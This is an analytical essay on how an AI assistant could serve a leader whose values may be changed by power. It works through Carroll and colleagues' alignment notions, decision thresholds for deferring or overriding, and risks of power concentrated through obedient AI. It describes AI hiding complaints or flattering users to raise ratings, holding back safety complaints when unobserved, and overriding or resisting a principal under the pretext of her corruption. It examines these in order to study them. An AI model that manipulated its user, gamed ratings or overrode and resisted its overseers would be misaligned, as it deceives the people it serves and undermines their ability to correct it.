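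Hiding complaints looks like manipulation, but the scores could be exactly the same if an assistant had shown Ruth how her exceptions delayed other patients. She would have hated refusing relatives at first and approved of it later. Carroll and colleagues make the same point with an example in which an AI turns a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist. With a different story, the same mathematics can describe influence that seems desirable, so the scores alone may not be enough to tell which changes are good.

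### Eight notions of alignment

Carroll and colleagues compare eight notions of what it means to serve someone whose preferences change. The table applies them to the new chief executive's complaints and to the 20 cases on which the ward doctor and the executive disagree.

| Notion | Whose preferences count | Hides the complaints? | Reviews the 20 cases? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial reward | Hers when the AI learned them | No | Only if it learned them on the ward |
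| Real-time reward | Hers at each moment | Yes | Not while her concern is 0.2 |
| Myopic reward | Hers now, looking one step ahead | No | No |
| Constrained real-time reward | Hers at each moment, with no influence allowed | No | No |
| Final reward | Hers at the end | Yes | Only if she ends up wanting it |
| Natural shifts reward | Those she would have had without the AI | No | No |
| Privileged reward | One set chosen as correct | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice |
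| ParetoUD | All those she could have | No | Either answer is allowed |

An AI that serves her initial preferences can still have a reason to change her, as Carroll and colleagues show. In an example they adapt from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would hate the life. An AI that served his initial ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, however miserable he became. Using initial preferences can also hold a person to values she no longer has. If the hospital group bought its assistant two years after the chief executive's promotion, her "initial" concern would be 0.2, and the assistant would go on neglecting the 20 cases even if she later began to care about them again. Asking her again every year might not help, because she may simply repeat values that the system has helped keep in place.

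Three of the notions use her current preferences. Real-time reward resembles the way recommendation systems learn from clicks, and it gives an AI a reason to make people easier to please. Myopic reward removes that reason in the complaints example, because the AI considers only the first month, which scores −10. But a myopic system will also choose clickbait, which wins a click today and loses the reader's trust later. Under constrained real-time reward, the AI may not alter how her preferences develop. That stops it from hiding complaints, but also from showing her neglected cases if they might revive her concern.

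Under final reward, an AI's actions are judged by the person's later preferences, on the reasoning that people's judgement usually improves with time. But this also lets the AI shape those preferences so that the person approves of what it did. Carroll and colleagues think the usual way of training chatbots on people's ratings resembles final reward, because people rate an answer after reading it. A chatbot can therefore get higher ratings by flattering them or hiding information.

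Natural shifts reward uses the preferences she would have had if the AI had never existed. This allows her to grow while discounting the AI's influence. In the hospital, though, the job changed her before the assistant did anything, so her "natural" preferences are those of the executive with a concern of 0.2. Using them does not protect her from the effects of power. Privileged reward could offer some protection, for instance by using what she would want if she were better informed, but somebody would have to choose the right preferences for her.

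Carroll and colleagues' ParetoUD is the most cautious rule. The AI may follow a plan only if every self she could become would score it at least as highly as doing nothing. Among those plans, it chooses one that it can't improve for one self without making it worse for another. For the complaints, only doing nothing passes. The rule permits more for the staff reviews, at least if the ward doctor and the executive are the only selves that count. If the executive's own time was worth 1 unit a review, the assistant saves her 25 units a month on the 50 cases she already reviews. Reviewing the 20 disputed cases reduces that gain by only 4, so she would rather have all 95 cases reviewed than have no assistant. Reviewing 75 cases and reviewing 95 both pass, and the rule gives no basis for choosing between them.

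Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight notions of alignment either risk the AI influencing people in undesirable ways or are too cautious to be practical. Their model assumes that the AI knows a person's preferences and how they change, so better information would not remove the difficulty. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help friends whose wishes change, even without a theory of how to do it.

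### Replies from 2025 and 2026

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, think ParetoUD would often recommend doing nothing. They regard influence as unavoidable and propose five limits on it. An AI should not set a person's short-term wants against her deeper values, and she should be able to endorse the outcome when she looks back. It should limit how far and how fast it changes her preferences, and should not make her factual beliefs less accurate. When it is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open.

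The limit on speed and distance would rule out a rapid campaign to make the chief executive indifferent. The test of looking back is much weaker because it relies on the preferences she ends up with. Diane, who drifted into ignoring complaints, would pass it. Kanwal and Tran also admit that comparing a person with how she would have developed without the AI is inadequate when that development is already harmful, as in addiction. Power may be another such case. They don't specify the size of each limit, and they accept that choosing it involves moral judgement.

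Changes in people's preferences are hard to interpret. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked 404 people which of two imaginary patients should receive a kidney. Each patient had eight characteristics, such as years on the waiting list and number of dependent children. Participants judged 60 pairs in each of three to five sessions, with up to three days between sessions. When the same pair came up again, they changed their answer about 6 to 20 per cent of the time.

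Keswani and colleagues sorted the participants into four groups by how stable their answers and their apparent ways of deciding were. In two of the groups, 196 people in all, participants tended to rely on fewer characteristics as the sessions went on. They may have been tired, or they may have worked out what mattered most to them. An AI should probably ignore the change if they were tired and follow it if they had worked out what mattered, but the participants' choices did not show which had happened.

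When the chief executive stops asking about nurses' home lives, her assistant faces the same difficulty. Nobody in the kidney study gained any power, and the patients were imaginary, so the results are not evidence of how office changes people. They do support asking leaders for their reasons as well as watching their choices, which is what Keswani and colleagues recommend. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) argues on theoretical grounds that a ranking of options contains no information about why someone holds it.

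### Two errors and a threshold

If the assistant mistakes role adaptation for corruption, it would override a leader who was doing her job. It might also block a legitimate change in her values, such as Ruth's, which is the second risk Ammann warns about. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) likewise warns that holding people to their current values may prevent the experiences through which values often change.

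It can also treat corruption as adaptation to the role and so entrench it. Diane ignores complaints, so her assistant learns to put them at the bottom of her inbox. She then sees fewer of them and cares less about them, which gives the assistant more evidence that they don't matter to her, and after a year neither of them would have any reason to bring complaints up.

Whether an AI should defer to a leader or override her depends on how likely it is that power has corrupted her and how much harm each error would do. Suppose that wrongly deferring to a corrupted leader does 10 units of harm and wrongly overriding a sound one does 40. If *p* is the probability that she is corrupted, deferring has an expected harm of 10*p* and overriding has an expected harm of 40(1 − *p*), so overriding has the lower expected harm only when *p* is above 0.8. In general, the threshold is the harm of wrongly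 overriding divided by the sum of the two harms.

That threshold is hard to meet, because corruption requires both that a leader's values have changed and that no legitimate purpose called for the change. The assistant might be 90 per cent sure that the chief executive's values have changed and, if they have, 80 per cent sure that no legitimate purpose called for it. The probability of corruption would then be 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, which is too low for the assistant to override her.

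Instead of deferring or overriding, the assistant could show her the month's neglected cases. Suppose this takes 0.5 units of her time and, if power has corrupted her, has a 30 per cent chance of changing her mind before any harm is done. The expected harm is then 0.5 + 7*p*, which is lower than the expected harm of deferring in silence when *p* is above about 0.17. This option also raises the threshold for overriding her from 0.8 to about 0.84, because the assistant now has a better alternative.

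Other easy steps work similarly. The assistant could ask why she no longer wants to see requests about shifts. She might answer that a deputy now handles them, which it could check. If she answered that nurses always complain, that would be less reassuring. The assistant could also keep rejected complaints for 90 days instead of deleting them, so that she or her successor could still act on them. All these steps help a leader who is honestly mistaken, and none of them takes a decision away from her. They still influence her, though, so the assistant should again present the cases neutrally.

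The threshold is only as accurate as the estimates behind it. If wrongly deferring would do 160 units of harm instead of 10, the threshold for overriding falls to 0.2. Decisions with stakes this high, such as closing a hospital, can usually wait a few days. Asking the board to confirm the decision would prevent most of the harm that overriding the leader would prevent, while doing much less harm itself.

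### Following norms instead of preferences

All eight notions start from somebody's preferences. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, propose that an AI should instead follow norms suited to its social role. On this view, a self-driving car should obey the rules of the road whatever its passenger wants, and a general-purpose assistant should live up to the ideal of a good assistant.

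Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that an ideal assistant wouldn't assume it knows what a person wants, or pretend that a hard choice has an obvious answer. It would let the person's values change in acceptable ways without manipulating them. It would also respect other people, so it might try to dissuade someone who wishes harm out of anger, and refuse if asked to harm others directly. They point out that developers already do something similar, because the people who rate a chatbot's answers usually judge whether the answers are helpful, harmless and truthful, not whether they personally like them.

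Everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate the norms and receive a justification for them that nobody could reasonably reject. Applbaum applies a similar standard to people in professional roles. If the parties can't agree, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest using norms the parties would hypothetically agree on.

In the hospital, this would remove some of the earlier difficulties. If nurses, managers and patients agree that somebody with the authority to act must review every request from staff, the assistant can send the 20 disputed cases to a deputy. It doesn't need to know whether the chief executive's concern is 1 or 0.2, or whether power corrupted her. Nurses would get an answer even if she kept changing her mind about them.

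The approach works less well where the norms leave the decision to her. If she may spend £1 million on either staff training or shorter queues, the assistant has to help her choose. If she has stopped caring about staff, it then matters again whether she had a good reason. The ideal of a good assistant doesn't settle this, because it requires the assistant to allow acceptable changes in her values but doesn't define which changes are acceptable. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that the line between legitimate and illegitimate change is hard to draw. One proposal is to draw it according to how far she determined the change herself.

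Somebody also has to choose the norms. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) observes that people accept many different social and legal norms, and raises the question of which ones AI should follow. *Position* (2026) argues that developers should begin with a non-negotiable minimum, even though it would rule out many preferences that people have. In the hospital, patients might accept a rule that staff complaints can wait for a month, but nurses would not. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that the people most exposed to a harm should sometimes have more say, partly because they know more about it. Both groups have relevant knowledge here, since nurses know which alarms are broken and patients know what it is like to wait in pain.

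So norms shift much of the problem, rather than removing it, to a debate about rules. That debate is easier to settle and much harder to abuse than one about whether a particular woman has stopped caring, because a hospital can publicly debate a rule about complaints before anyone knows which leader it will inconvenience.

Training an AI to follow norms may also be difficult. *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* (2026) argues that a duty of confidentiality rules out disclosing a secret, rather than leaving people to weigh the harm against the benefits, but that training by reward turns the duty into a penalty, which a system will weigh against whatever else it wants. If this is right, an assistant trained to pass on safety complaints might hold one back when pleasing the chief executive would earn it more reward and nobody would notice. The remedy would be to enforce the norm outside the AI.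 For example, the hospital's complaints system could send every safety complaint straight to a safety officer, through a channel the assistant can't alter.

### An excuse for disobedience

The most serious objection to letting an AI judge its principal is that it would have a ready excuse for disobeying her. It could conclude that power had made the chief executive arrogant if she overruled it, or that she was escaping scrutiny if she tried to switch it off. Any behaviour fits some combination of wants and ways of planning, so the AI could treat whatever she did as evidence against her.

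An assistant could wrongly judge a leader to be corrupt without being malicious. If it had learned to give staff twice the weight they deserve, it would see a sound leader as corrupt. A rival who wanted the leader's job could also feed it misleading complaints. One faulty assistant could do more damage than one faulty executive. If 200 hospital groups used the same system, and it wrongly judged one leader in 20 to be corrupt, it would override ten sound leaders.

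An AI that could never question its principal would also be unsafe, because it would help a corrupted leader as diligently as a good one. The best approach is to let the assistant raise doubts about the leader but not act on its own verdict. It may ask for her reasons, show her what she has missed, refuse to take part in serious harm, and report to the board through a channel people have set up for that purpose. It must not make decisions in her place, deceive her, or resist when she corrects it or switches it off. An assistant that used corruption as an excuse would then gain little, because the most it could do on its own authority is decline a task.

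An assistant's reports about a leader can do harm too, so the board should decide in advance what they contain. If the assistant sends the same figures every month, such as the number of unread complaints, it can't choose only those that make her look bad. The board can also check a count of unread complaints, which it can't do with an assistant's impression that she has grown cold.

The chief executive could add this arrangement to the promises she makes before taking office. She might instruct the assistant to show her neglected cases every month and to tell the board if she ever cancels the instruction. She could then cancel it at any time, but the board would find out, and the assistant would be following her own instruction when it told them.

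If a corrupted leader is about to do something terrible and the board is slow to act, an assistant that only refuses and reports will fail to prevent some harm it could have prevented. Under the losses assumed earlier, refusing and reporting is still the better choice unless the assistant is more than 80 per cent sure of its verdict, and an assistant with faulty values could be very sure and still be wrong. The arrangement also depends on a board that can overrule the chief executive. If she has appointed all its members, they may pass the assistant's reports back to her.

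## People who control advanced AI have no established role to be judged by

Other people ran hospital groups before the hospital's chief executive did. If the board wonders whether five minutes is too little time for her to spend on a staffing request, it can find out how long other chief executives spend and which of them served their staff and patients well. The board can then compare her conduct with a role baseline, which is the conduct expected of a conscientious person in that role.

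Now suppose that Helen and two colleagues direct an AI system that can do the work of a million office staff and will soon be able to do the work of engineers, police officers and soldiers. In her first year, Helen met anyone on her safety team who had an objection. Two years later, she answers objections in a line or two, calls the public "users" and talks mostly about staying ahead of her rivals. She has changed in the same three ways as the hospital's chief executive, but nobody has held her position before.

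Helen is also the chief executive of a company, a job thousands of people have done. Their example shows how a conscientious person runs a business, but not how she should direct a workforce that obeys every order and could one day overpower a government.

### What makes up a role baseline

Predecessors show which changes tend to come with a job. Gerald Ford and Jimmy Carter each tried to run the White House without a chief of staff, and both eventually appointed one. A later president who appointed one in his first week and became harder to reach would have a good defence, because two presidents had tried the alternative and given it up.

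But predecessors' conduct shows only what is usual. If nine of a city's last ten mayors took bribes, a new mayor who took them would be typical and still corrupt. People need something else, such as written duties or court findings, to tell which predecessors were conscientious. The table compares what people can use to assess a judge, a head of government and Helen.

| Source of the baseline | Judge | Head of government | Helen |
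|---|---|---|---|
| Predecessors | Generations of judges, many with published judgments | Earlier leaders, whose records historians and opponents have examined | None |
| Written duties | Law, an oath and codes of conduct | A constitution and ordinary law | Company law and her company's own promises |
| Peers | Judges who hear similar cases | Leaders of other countries | A few rivals who keep much of their work secret |
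| Review | Appeal courts | Courts, a legislature and the press | A board and auditors, who may need AI to follow what her system does |
| Removal | A set procedure for misconduct | An election or a vote of the legislature | Her board, while it can still take the system away from her |

Helen has some parts of an established role, and some of the missing parts are easier to supply than others. A legislature could write duties for her within a year, but nobody can give her predecessors. Her decisions would also be hard to review. An appeal court can read a whole judgment, but if Helen's system takes a million actions a day, her auditors might examine only 1,000 of them. To judge those actions, the auditors would also need to know what a conscientious person in her position would have done, and there is no established standard to tell them.

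Removal may be the most fragile of the five. When a hospital board dismisses its chief executive, the staff start taking orders from her successor the next morning. Helen's system follows instructions from whoever has the passwords, so she could stay in control by changing them before the board met.

### When a ruler no longer needs people

A role usually restrains even a very powerful person. Hamilton and Biggart argued that this is because subordinates may stop obeying a boss who ignores what her position requires. Overbeck and Park point out that her board may also remove her. They extend the argument to despots, who need guards and money to stay in power and can get them only by behaving as people expect a despot to behave.

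Emerson's *Power-Dependence Relations* gives a reason to think that roles come from this kind of dependence. He treats power as a relationship in which each side depends on the other, and which tends towards balance. In his theory, that tendency produces norms, roles and status hierarchies. For example, nurses need the chief executive to approve their leave, and she needs them to work at Christmas. They will probably settle on a rule about who works which holidays, and the nurses will then expect her to keep it. Helen's system doesn't need holidays, so she has no reason to develop such a rule with it. If Emerson is right, she lacks both a role and the process that would normally produce one.

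Attempts to seize power have sometimes depended on other people's cooperation. MacAskill and Davidson (2026), in *The importance of AI character*, describe the attempted Soviet coup of 1991. Its leaders ordered the commanders of a special forces unit, the Alpha Group, to storm the building where Boris Yeltsin and the democratic opposition were sheltering. The commanders refused, and the coup collapsed.

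Suppose an unlawful order needs 100 officials to carry it out, each has a 5 per cent chance of refusing, and one refusal is enough to stop it. If they decide independently, the order has a 0.6 per cent chance of succeeding. If an AI that always obeys does the work of 90 of them, the chance rises to 60 per cent. Real officials influence one another, and a ruler can often replace one who refuses, so the order's chance of succeeding today is higher than 0.6 per cent. But replacing officials with obedient AI would remove many opportunities for someone to refuse.

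Helen would still depend on some people for a while. She would need chips, electricity and engineers, and other governments could threaten her. Some of that dependence would shrink if her AI learned to design chips and maintain its own data centres.

The AI itself could also refuse. MacAskill and Davidson imagine a general who tells an AI to build a regiment loyal only to him, and an AI that recognises a coup, refuses and reports him. Such an AI would partly restore the restraint that Hamilton and Biggart describe, because the general would again have to behave acceptably to get anything done. The main objection to relying on it, which MacAskill and Davidson also describe, is that someone determined to seize power will usually ignore an AI's protests or instruct it to behave differently. He may even be able to retrain it, which the leaders of the Soviet coup could not have done with the Alpha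 Group overnight. The Alpha Group's commanders could also disagree with other soldiers, whereas 10,000 copies of one AI would probably all refuse or all obey.

Refusals are also useful to observers. If half the ward managers stopped carrying out the chief executive's orders, the board would have good evidence that she had overstepped her role. But observers can't use the obedience of Helen's system to judge whether her orders were acceptable if it carries out every order.

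### Power that arrives faster than judgement

Some people who work on AI safety fear that even an AI that sincerely tries to help the person it works for could damage her values. They start from machine learning, where a system that works well on the kind of data it learned from may give absurd answers when the data change. Human moral judgement may have a similar weakness, because it also developed in a limited range of situations. An AI could give someone so much power, so quickly, that she keeps facing situations in which her values give her no reliable answer.

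Suppose Helen's engineers find that one of their simulations has produced creatures that seem to feel pain, and she has to decide whether they may switch it off. The answer might depend on whether they save a copy first, whether they ever intend to run that copy, and whether an identical simulation is running elsewhere. Helen may be a kind person and still have no idea what to decide. If she gives one answer on Monday and another on Thursday, power hasn't corrupted her, since her values are the same as before, and she hasn't adapted to her role either. She hasn't yet formed values that cover such cases, so even an AI that had learned her values perfectly couldn't use them to decide.

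The same people describe other ways a helpful AI could do harm. In searching for what Helen would like most, it could find something as addictive as a drug. It could also give her a wrong moral argument that she couldn't resist. Rivals could use their own AI systems to change her values deliberately, and they could easily measure their success by checking whether she had started doing what they wanted. An AI defending her would have a harder task, because it would have to distinguish manipulation from useful information.

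The comparison with machine learning has limits. People can notice that a question is unfamiliar and think about it explicitly, and human reasoning has coped with laws, money and nuclear physics, none of which existed when the brain evolved. Instinct can also correct bad reasoning. If a clever theory implied that Helen ought to kill a whole class of people, her horror should make her doubt it. But these safeguards take time. A judge may spend 20 years on cases that differ only slightly from those her teachers heard. If Helen faces ten unprecedented questions a week and believes that pausing would let a rival overtake her, she will be tempted to trust her first reaction.

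An observer would find it very hard to tell this confusion from corruption. Either one would make Helen's decisions look different from those she would once have made, and there would be no conscientious predecessor whose treatment of the simulated creatures could be compared with hers.

### Could secure power make people better?

Other writers on AI safety argue that near-absolute power might improve Helen. They accept that powerful people have often behaved terribly, but blame the struggle for power more than power itself. Many kings and their families risked torture and death if the king lost the throne. Kings also competed with other rulers for land and labour, and their courtiers told them what they wanted to hear. Somebody in secure control of an AI far more capable than any human would have no rivals to fear, more wealth than she could use, and an adviser that could tell her the truth.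 These writers also think that most people wish others more good than harm, and that people's characters change with their circumstances. They conclude that an ordinary person in that position would probably grow kinder over the years.

Critics reply with the case of Leopold II, who was both king of the Belgians and absolute ruler of the Congo Free State. He treated the Belgians tolerably, while his regime in the Congo killed and mutilated people on a vast scale. Since he was the same man in both places, the critics attribute the difference to his greater power over the Congolese. The optimists attribute it to rubber, which made cruelty profitable. The case can't settle this, because Leopold had both more power and more to gain in the Congo.

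The optimists' claim about fear has some experimental support. Maner and Mead found that leaders with a strong desire to dominate became more selfish when the hierarchy was unstable. But Overbeck and Park cite a 1982 study by Ng in which people with power usually favoured their own group when sharing out rewards, yet favoured the other group when Ng made their power less secure.

One possible explanation is that security reduces both fear and accountability. A leader whose position is safe has less to fear, which may make her less aggressive. She also has less need to justify herself, and Guinote's review found that accountability reduces the abuse of power. An experimenter could separate the two effects by guaranteeing some participants their position while still requiring them to explain their decisions to the people affected. Absolute power would free Helen from both fear and accountability,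 and the optimists' argument is much stronger about the loss of fear than about the loss of accountability.

Their argument about wealth is also only half right. A Russian noble who freed his serfs gave up much of his income, whereas Helen could make everyone on Earth comfortable and hardly notice the expense. If she cared about strangers even slightly, she might well do it. But her wealth and power would make her other wishes easy to satisfy too. If she also cared slightly about being admired, she could have her AI remove every criticism of her from the internet. If she was devoutly religious, she could have it convert a billion people. If power magnifies what is already there, as Guinote and Chen believe, we should expect both the generosity and the censorship.

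An honest adviser could prevent some disasters. In 1959, a regional party chief in the Soviet Union promised to triple meat production in a year. He met the target partly by slaughtering dairy cows and breeding stock, which ruined production in the following years. A capable AI would have warned Nikita Khrushchev of this. But rulers have often preferred advisers who agreed with them. Diane's ward managers praised her decisiveness without being told to, and an AI that learned from Helen's reactions could find out just as easily what she liked to hear. So the optimists may be wrong that a superhuman AI would flatter Helen only if she told it to, and that she would therefore know about the flattery because she could hardly forget giving the order.

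The optimists also think that even if Helen ruled badly at first, she would have decades or even centuries to reconsider. But in that time she might also do something that rules this out for good, such as ordering her AI never to let her change her mind. Suppose that each year she has a 5 per cent chance of starting to examine her values seriously and a 1 per cent chance of taking an irreversible step like that. She would then examine her values first in about five cases out of six. If both chances were 5 per cent, she would do so in only half of cases, however long she lived. Nobody knows the real chances. Critics add that people often improve because something has made them uncomfortable, as the queue made Ruth uncomfortable, and that Helen's AI could spare her all discomfort.

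The person who gains control may also be someone who cares little about others, since such people seem to be more common among the powerful than in the general population. One of the optimists guesses, with great uncertainty, that the people most likely to control such an AI have a 1 to 10 per cent chance of being cruel enough to bring about a horrible future.

The optimists are right that kings and laboratory managers tell us little about secure, near-absolute power, because all of them depended on other people and none was safe from losing power. But this weakens the evidence on both sides, so we can't conclude from Lord Acton's saying that Helen would become a tyrant, or from the responsible student judges in Overbeck and Park's experiments that she would rule well. Any prediction about her is mostly a guess about psychology, which is a poor reason to give somebody power that nobody could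 take back.

Both sides of this debate would prefer that nobody built an AI capable of taking over the world yet, or that such an AI followed moral standards instead of one person's orders. They disagree about whether it would be worse for one person to control such an AI or for millions of people to have one. The optimists fear that if millions of people had such systems, somebody would use one to build a weapon that nobody could defend against. The critics expect defences to improve along with weapons, and think that ordinary people with their own AI could resist a tyrant.

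### Baselines to borrow

If Helen's position has no baseline, it is hard to borrow one from similar offices, because two that resemble hers have nearly opposite standards. Like Helen, a national leader who can order a nuclear attack controls something that could kill millions, and a central bank governor makes technical decisions that affect everybody. People expect a nuclear commander to keep plans secret and hope never to use the weapons. They expect a central banker to act regularly, publish reasons and answer questions from the legislature. If Helen kept her system's abilities secret, she would look prudent by the nuclear commander's standard and evasive by the central banker's.

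Neither office closely matches Helen's position. Nuclear weapons are useful for little except threatening and destroying, whereas Helen's system could also write laws, run factories and teach children. Nuclear command also still depends on people. MacAskill and Davidson mention Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who in 1983 received a satellite alert of an American missile attack, correctly judged it to be a false alarm and did not report it. A central bank has a narrow purpose, such as keeping prices stable, and a legislature can change its powers, but Helen's system has no single purpose and she might be able to resist a legislature. Analogies are therefore most useful for particular decisions. For instance, if her system could launch weapons, she could hardly object to a rule that two people must agree first.

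We could also judge Helen by commitments she made before she gained power, as Parfit's young nobleman tried to bind himself before he inherited. If she promised never to use her system against political opponents and later used it to read a senator's e-mails, she would have departed from values she once professed, and we could see that without comparing her to a predecessor. The main problem is that she would interpret the promise herself. She might say that the senator was a criminal, not an opponent, and she might be right. Her promises would also cover only what she foresaw, and if she had always been ruthless, she might have promised very little.

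If several people controlled similar systems, we could compare them with one another. That could reveal a leader who behaves unusually, but it would miss a change they all share. Suppose five companies each used to test a new model for 30 days before releasing it. Four now test for 10 days, and the fifth, run by Helen, tests for 12. She looks like the most careful of the five, but all five may have cut their testing because they were racing one another. Her board should also compare what she does now with what she did at the start. With only five companies, all secretive, even an unusual leader would be hard to identify.

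The remaining option is to write a mandate before anyone has the power. People are more likely to agree on fair limits when they don't know whom the limits will bind. MacAskill and Davidson propose something similar for AI systems, which they call compromise alignment. A broad coalition of those with real power, such as governments, would work out in advance how AI should behave and check that the companies' systems complied. In one example, a country fears that a rival with better AI will overthrow its government. The two countries negotiate a shared constitution for their AI systems and verify it, so each knows what the other's AI will refuse to do.

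They also argue that some good rules would cost companies very little. Constitutional crises are rare, so customers hardly ever see how an AI behaves in one and won't choose a product based on that behavior. A company could therefore train its AI to refuse to help with a coup without losing much business.

Helen can't adjust a mandate written in advance to suit herself, as she could a promise of her own, but the people who write it may fail to foresee what she will face. A mandate written in 2020 might not have covered systems that can carry out long tasks by themselves. Someone would have to interpret and revise it, and that person should not depend on Helen. The coalition that writes the mandate may also leave out people without power, who have the most to lose.

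Of these, a mandate written in advance comes closest to a real baseline, because it can set out Helen's duties, who will review her, and how they can remove her. Reviewers could then use her earlier promises and her rivals' conduct to help them apply it.

### The duties people have written so far

Developers have begun to publish standards for their AI. MacAskill and Davidson name Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude and OpenAI's model spec as documents that have drawn attention to whether AI should be obedient or ethical. These documents are mainly about how a model should behave, so they don't help us judge how long Helen should spend on an objection from her safety team. They could indirectly restrain the people in charge, because a model trained to refuse certain requests may refuse them from anyone, but the company that writes such a document can usually rewrite it.

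In September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that the accord is one page long and that Trump described the approach as companies policing themselves.

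Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes the agreement's four layers. Companies agree to monitor what their models can do, particularly in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical threats, and to make sure the models don't break into other systems. An internal team checks that these controls work, and an independent auditor or evaluator then assesses them. An independent board committee receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

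The accord would help Helen's board somewhat, since it provides for outside review and gives a group of directors a definite job. But all four layers concern the model and the company's controls over it. If Helen used a perfectly reliable system with no security flaws to find compromising facts about every member of the legislature, her auditor could truthfully report that the controls had worked. The board committee might still object, but its reasons would have to come from outside the accord.

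The accord is also unfinished. It isn't a law, and Business Standard notes that it neither appoints a common auditor nor specifies one method of testing. The companies have agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that officials from the task force have since met the companies and set that deadline. Crowell & Moring explain that a separate government report on the risks and opportunities of AI is due about 120 days after Trump announced the group responsible for it on 4 October 2026, which would be early February 2027. Either effort could lead to firmer duties, but neither has yet established what a person who directs such a system owes to everyone else.

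### What an AI can conclude about Helen

Suppose Helen's AI assistant, which tries to learn her values, notices that she now answers her safety team's objections in a line or two. Before noticing this, it put the probability that power had corrupted her at 20 per cent. It estimates that 80 per cent of corrupted leaders in her position would answer so briefly. To update the probability, it also needs to estimate what percentage of conscientious leaders would do the same.

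If Helen ran a hospital group, the assistant could use other hospital groups to estimate how often conscientious leaders answer this briefly. If that figure were 10 per cent, the probability that power had corrupted Helen would be (0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1), or 67 per cent. But nobody has observed a conscientious leader in Helen's actual position, so the assistant has no such figure. The table shows how much the probability depends on it.

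| Conscientious leaders who would answer as briefly | Probability that power has corrupted Helen |
|---|---|
| 5% | 80% |
| 10% | 67% |
| 50% | 29% |
| 90% | 18% |

Watching Helen for another ten years wouldn't supply the missing figure, because the figure is about other people. If the assistant estimated it from Helen, its only example, it would treat whatever she did as normal for the job and never find anything wrong with her.

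It can still learn a lot without a baseline. It can measure how much her conduct has changed and check whether she has kept her promises. If she says she is brief because her rivals are close behind, it can see whether she gives longer answers once they fall back. It can also find out who gains and loses from her decisions, and whether she gives her staff the same reasons she gives the public. This evidence could show that her values had probably changed or that she was deceiving people, but not whether a legitimate purpose of her position called for the change, because nobody has settled what that purpose is.

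The assistant doesn't always need to know. With the harms assumed for the hospital's assistant, showing the leader what she had neglected was better than keeping quiet or overriding her whenever the probability was between about 17 and 84 per cent. Every figure in the table falls within that range, so Helen's assistant could show her the month's unanswered objections whichever figure was right. The range might be different for Helen, though, because wrongly deferring to her and wrongly overriding her could both do far more harm than in a hospital.

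Some conduct would be suspicious whatever Helen's role turned out to be. Nagel says that no office can justify certain acts, such as massacres. Helen would also have a hard time justifying anything that stopped other people from ever deciding what her role should be, such as dismissing her auditors, hiding her system's abilities from her board, or changing the passwords so that nobody could replace her. People disagree about what her mandate should contain, but they are very unlikely to agree on one that lets her stop them from deciding.

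She might answer that there was an emergency. If a hostile group had bribed two board members to hand over the system, changing the passwords could be responsible. A conscientious leader would then tell a court or the rest of the board what she had done, and give up sole control by a fixed date. The assistant can check whether she does both, even if it knows nothing about her predecessors.
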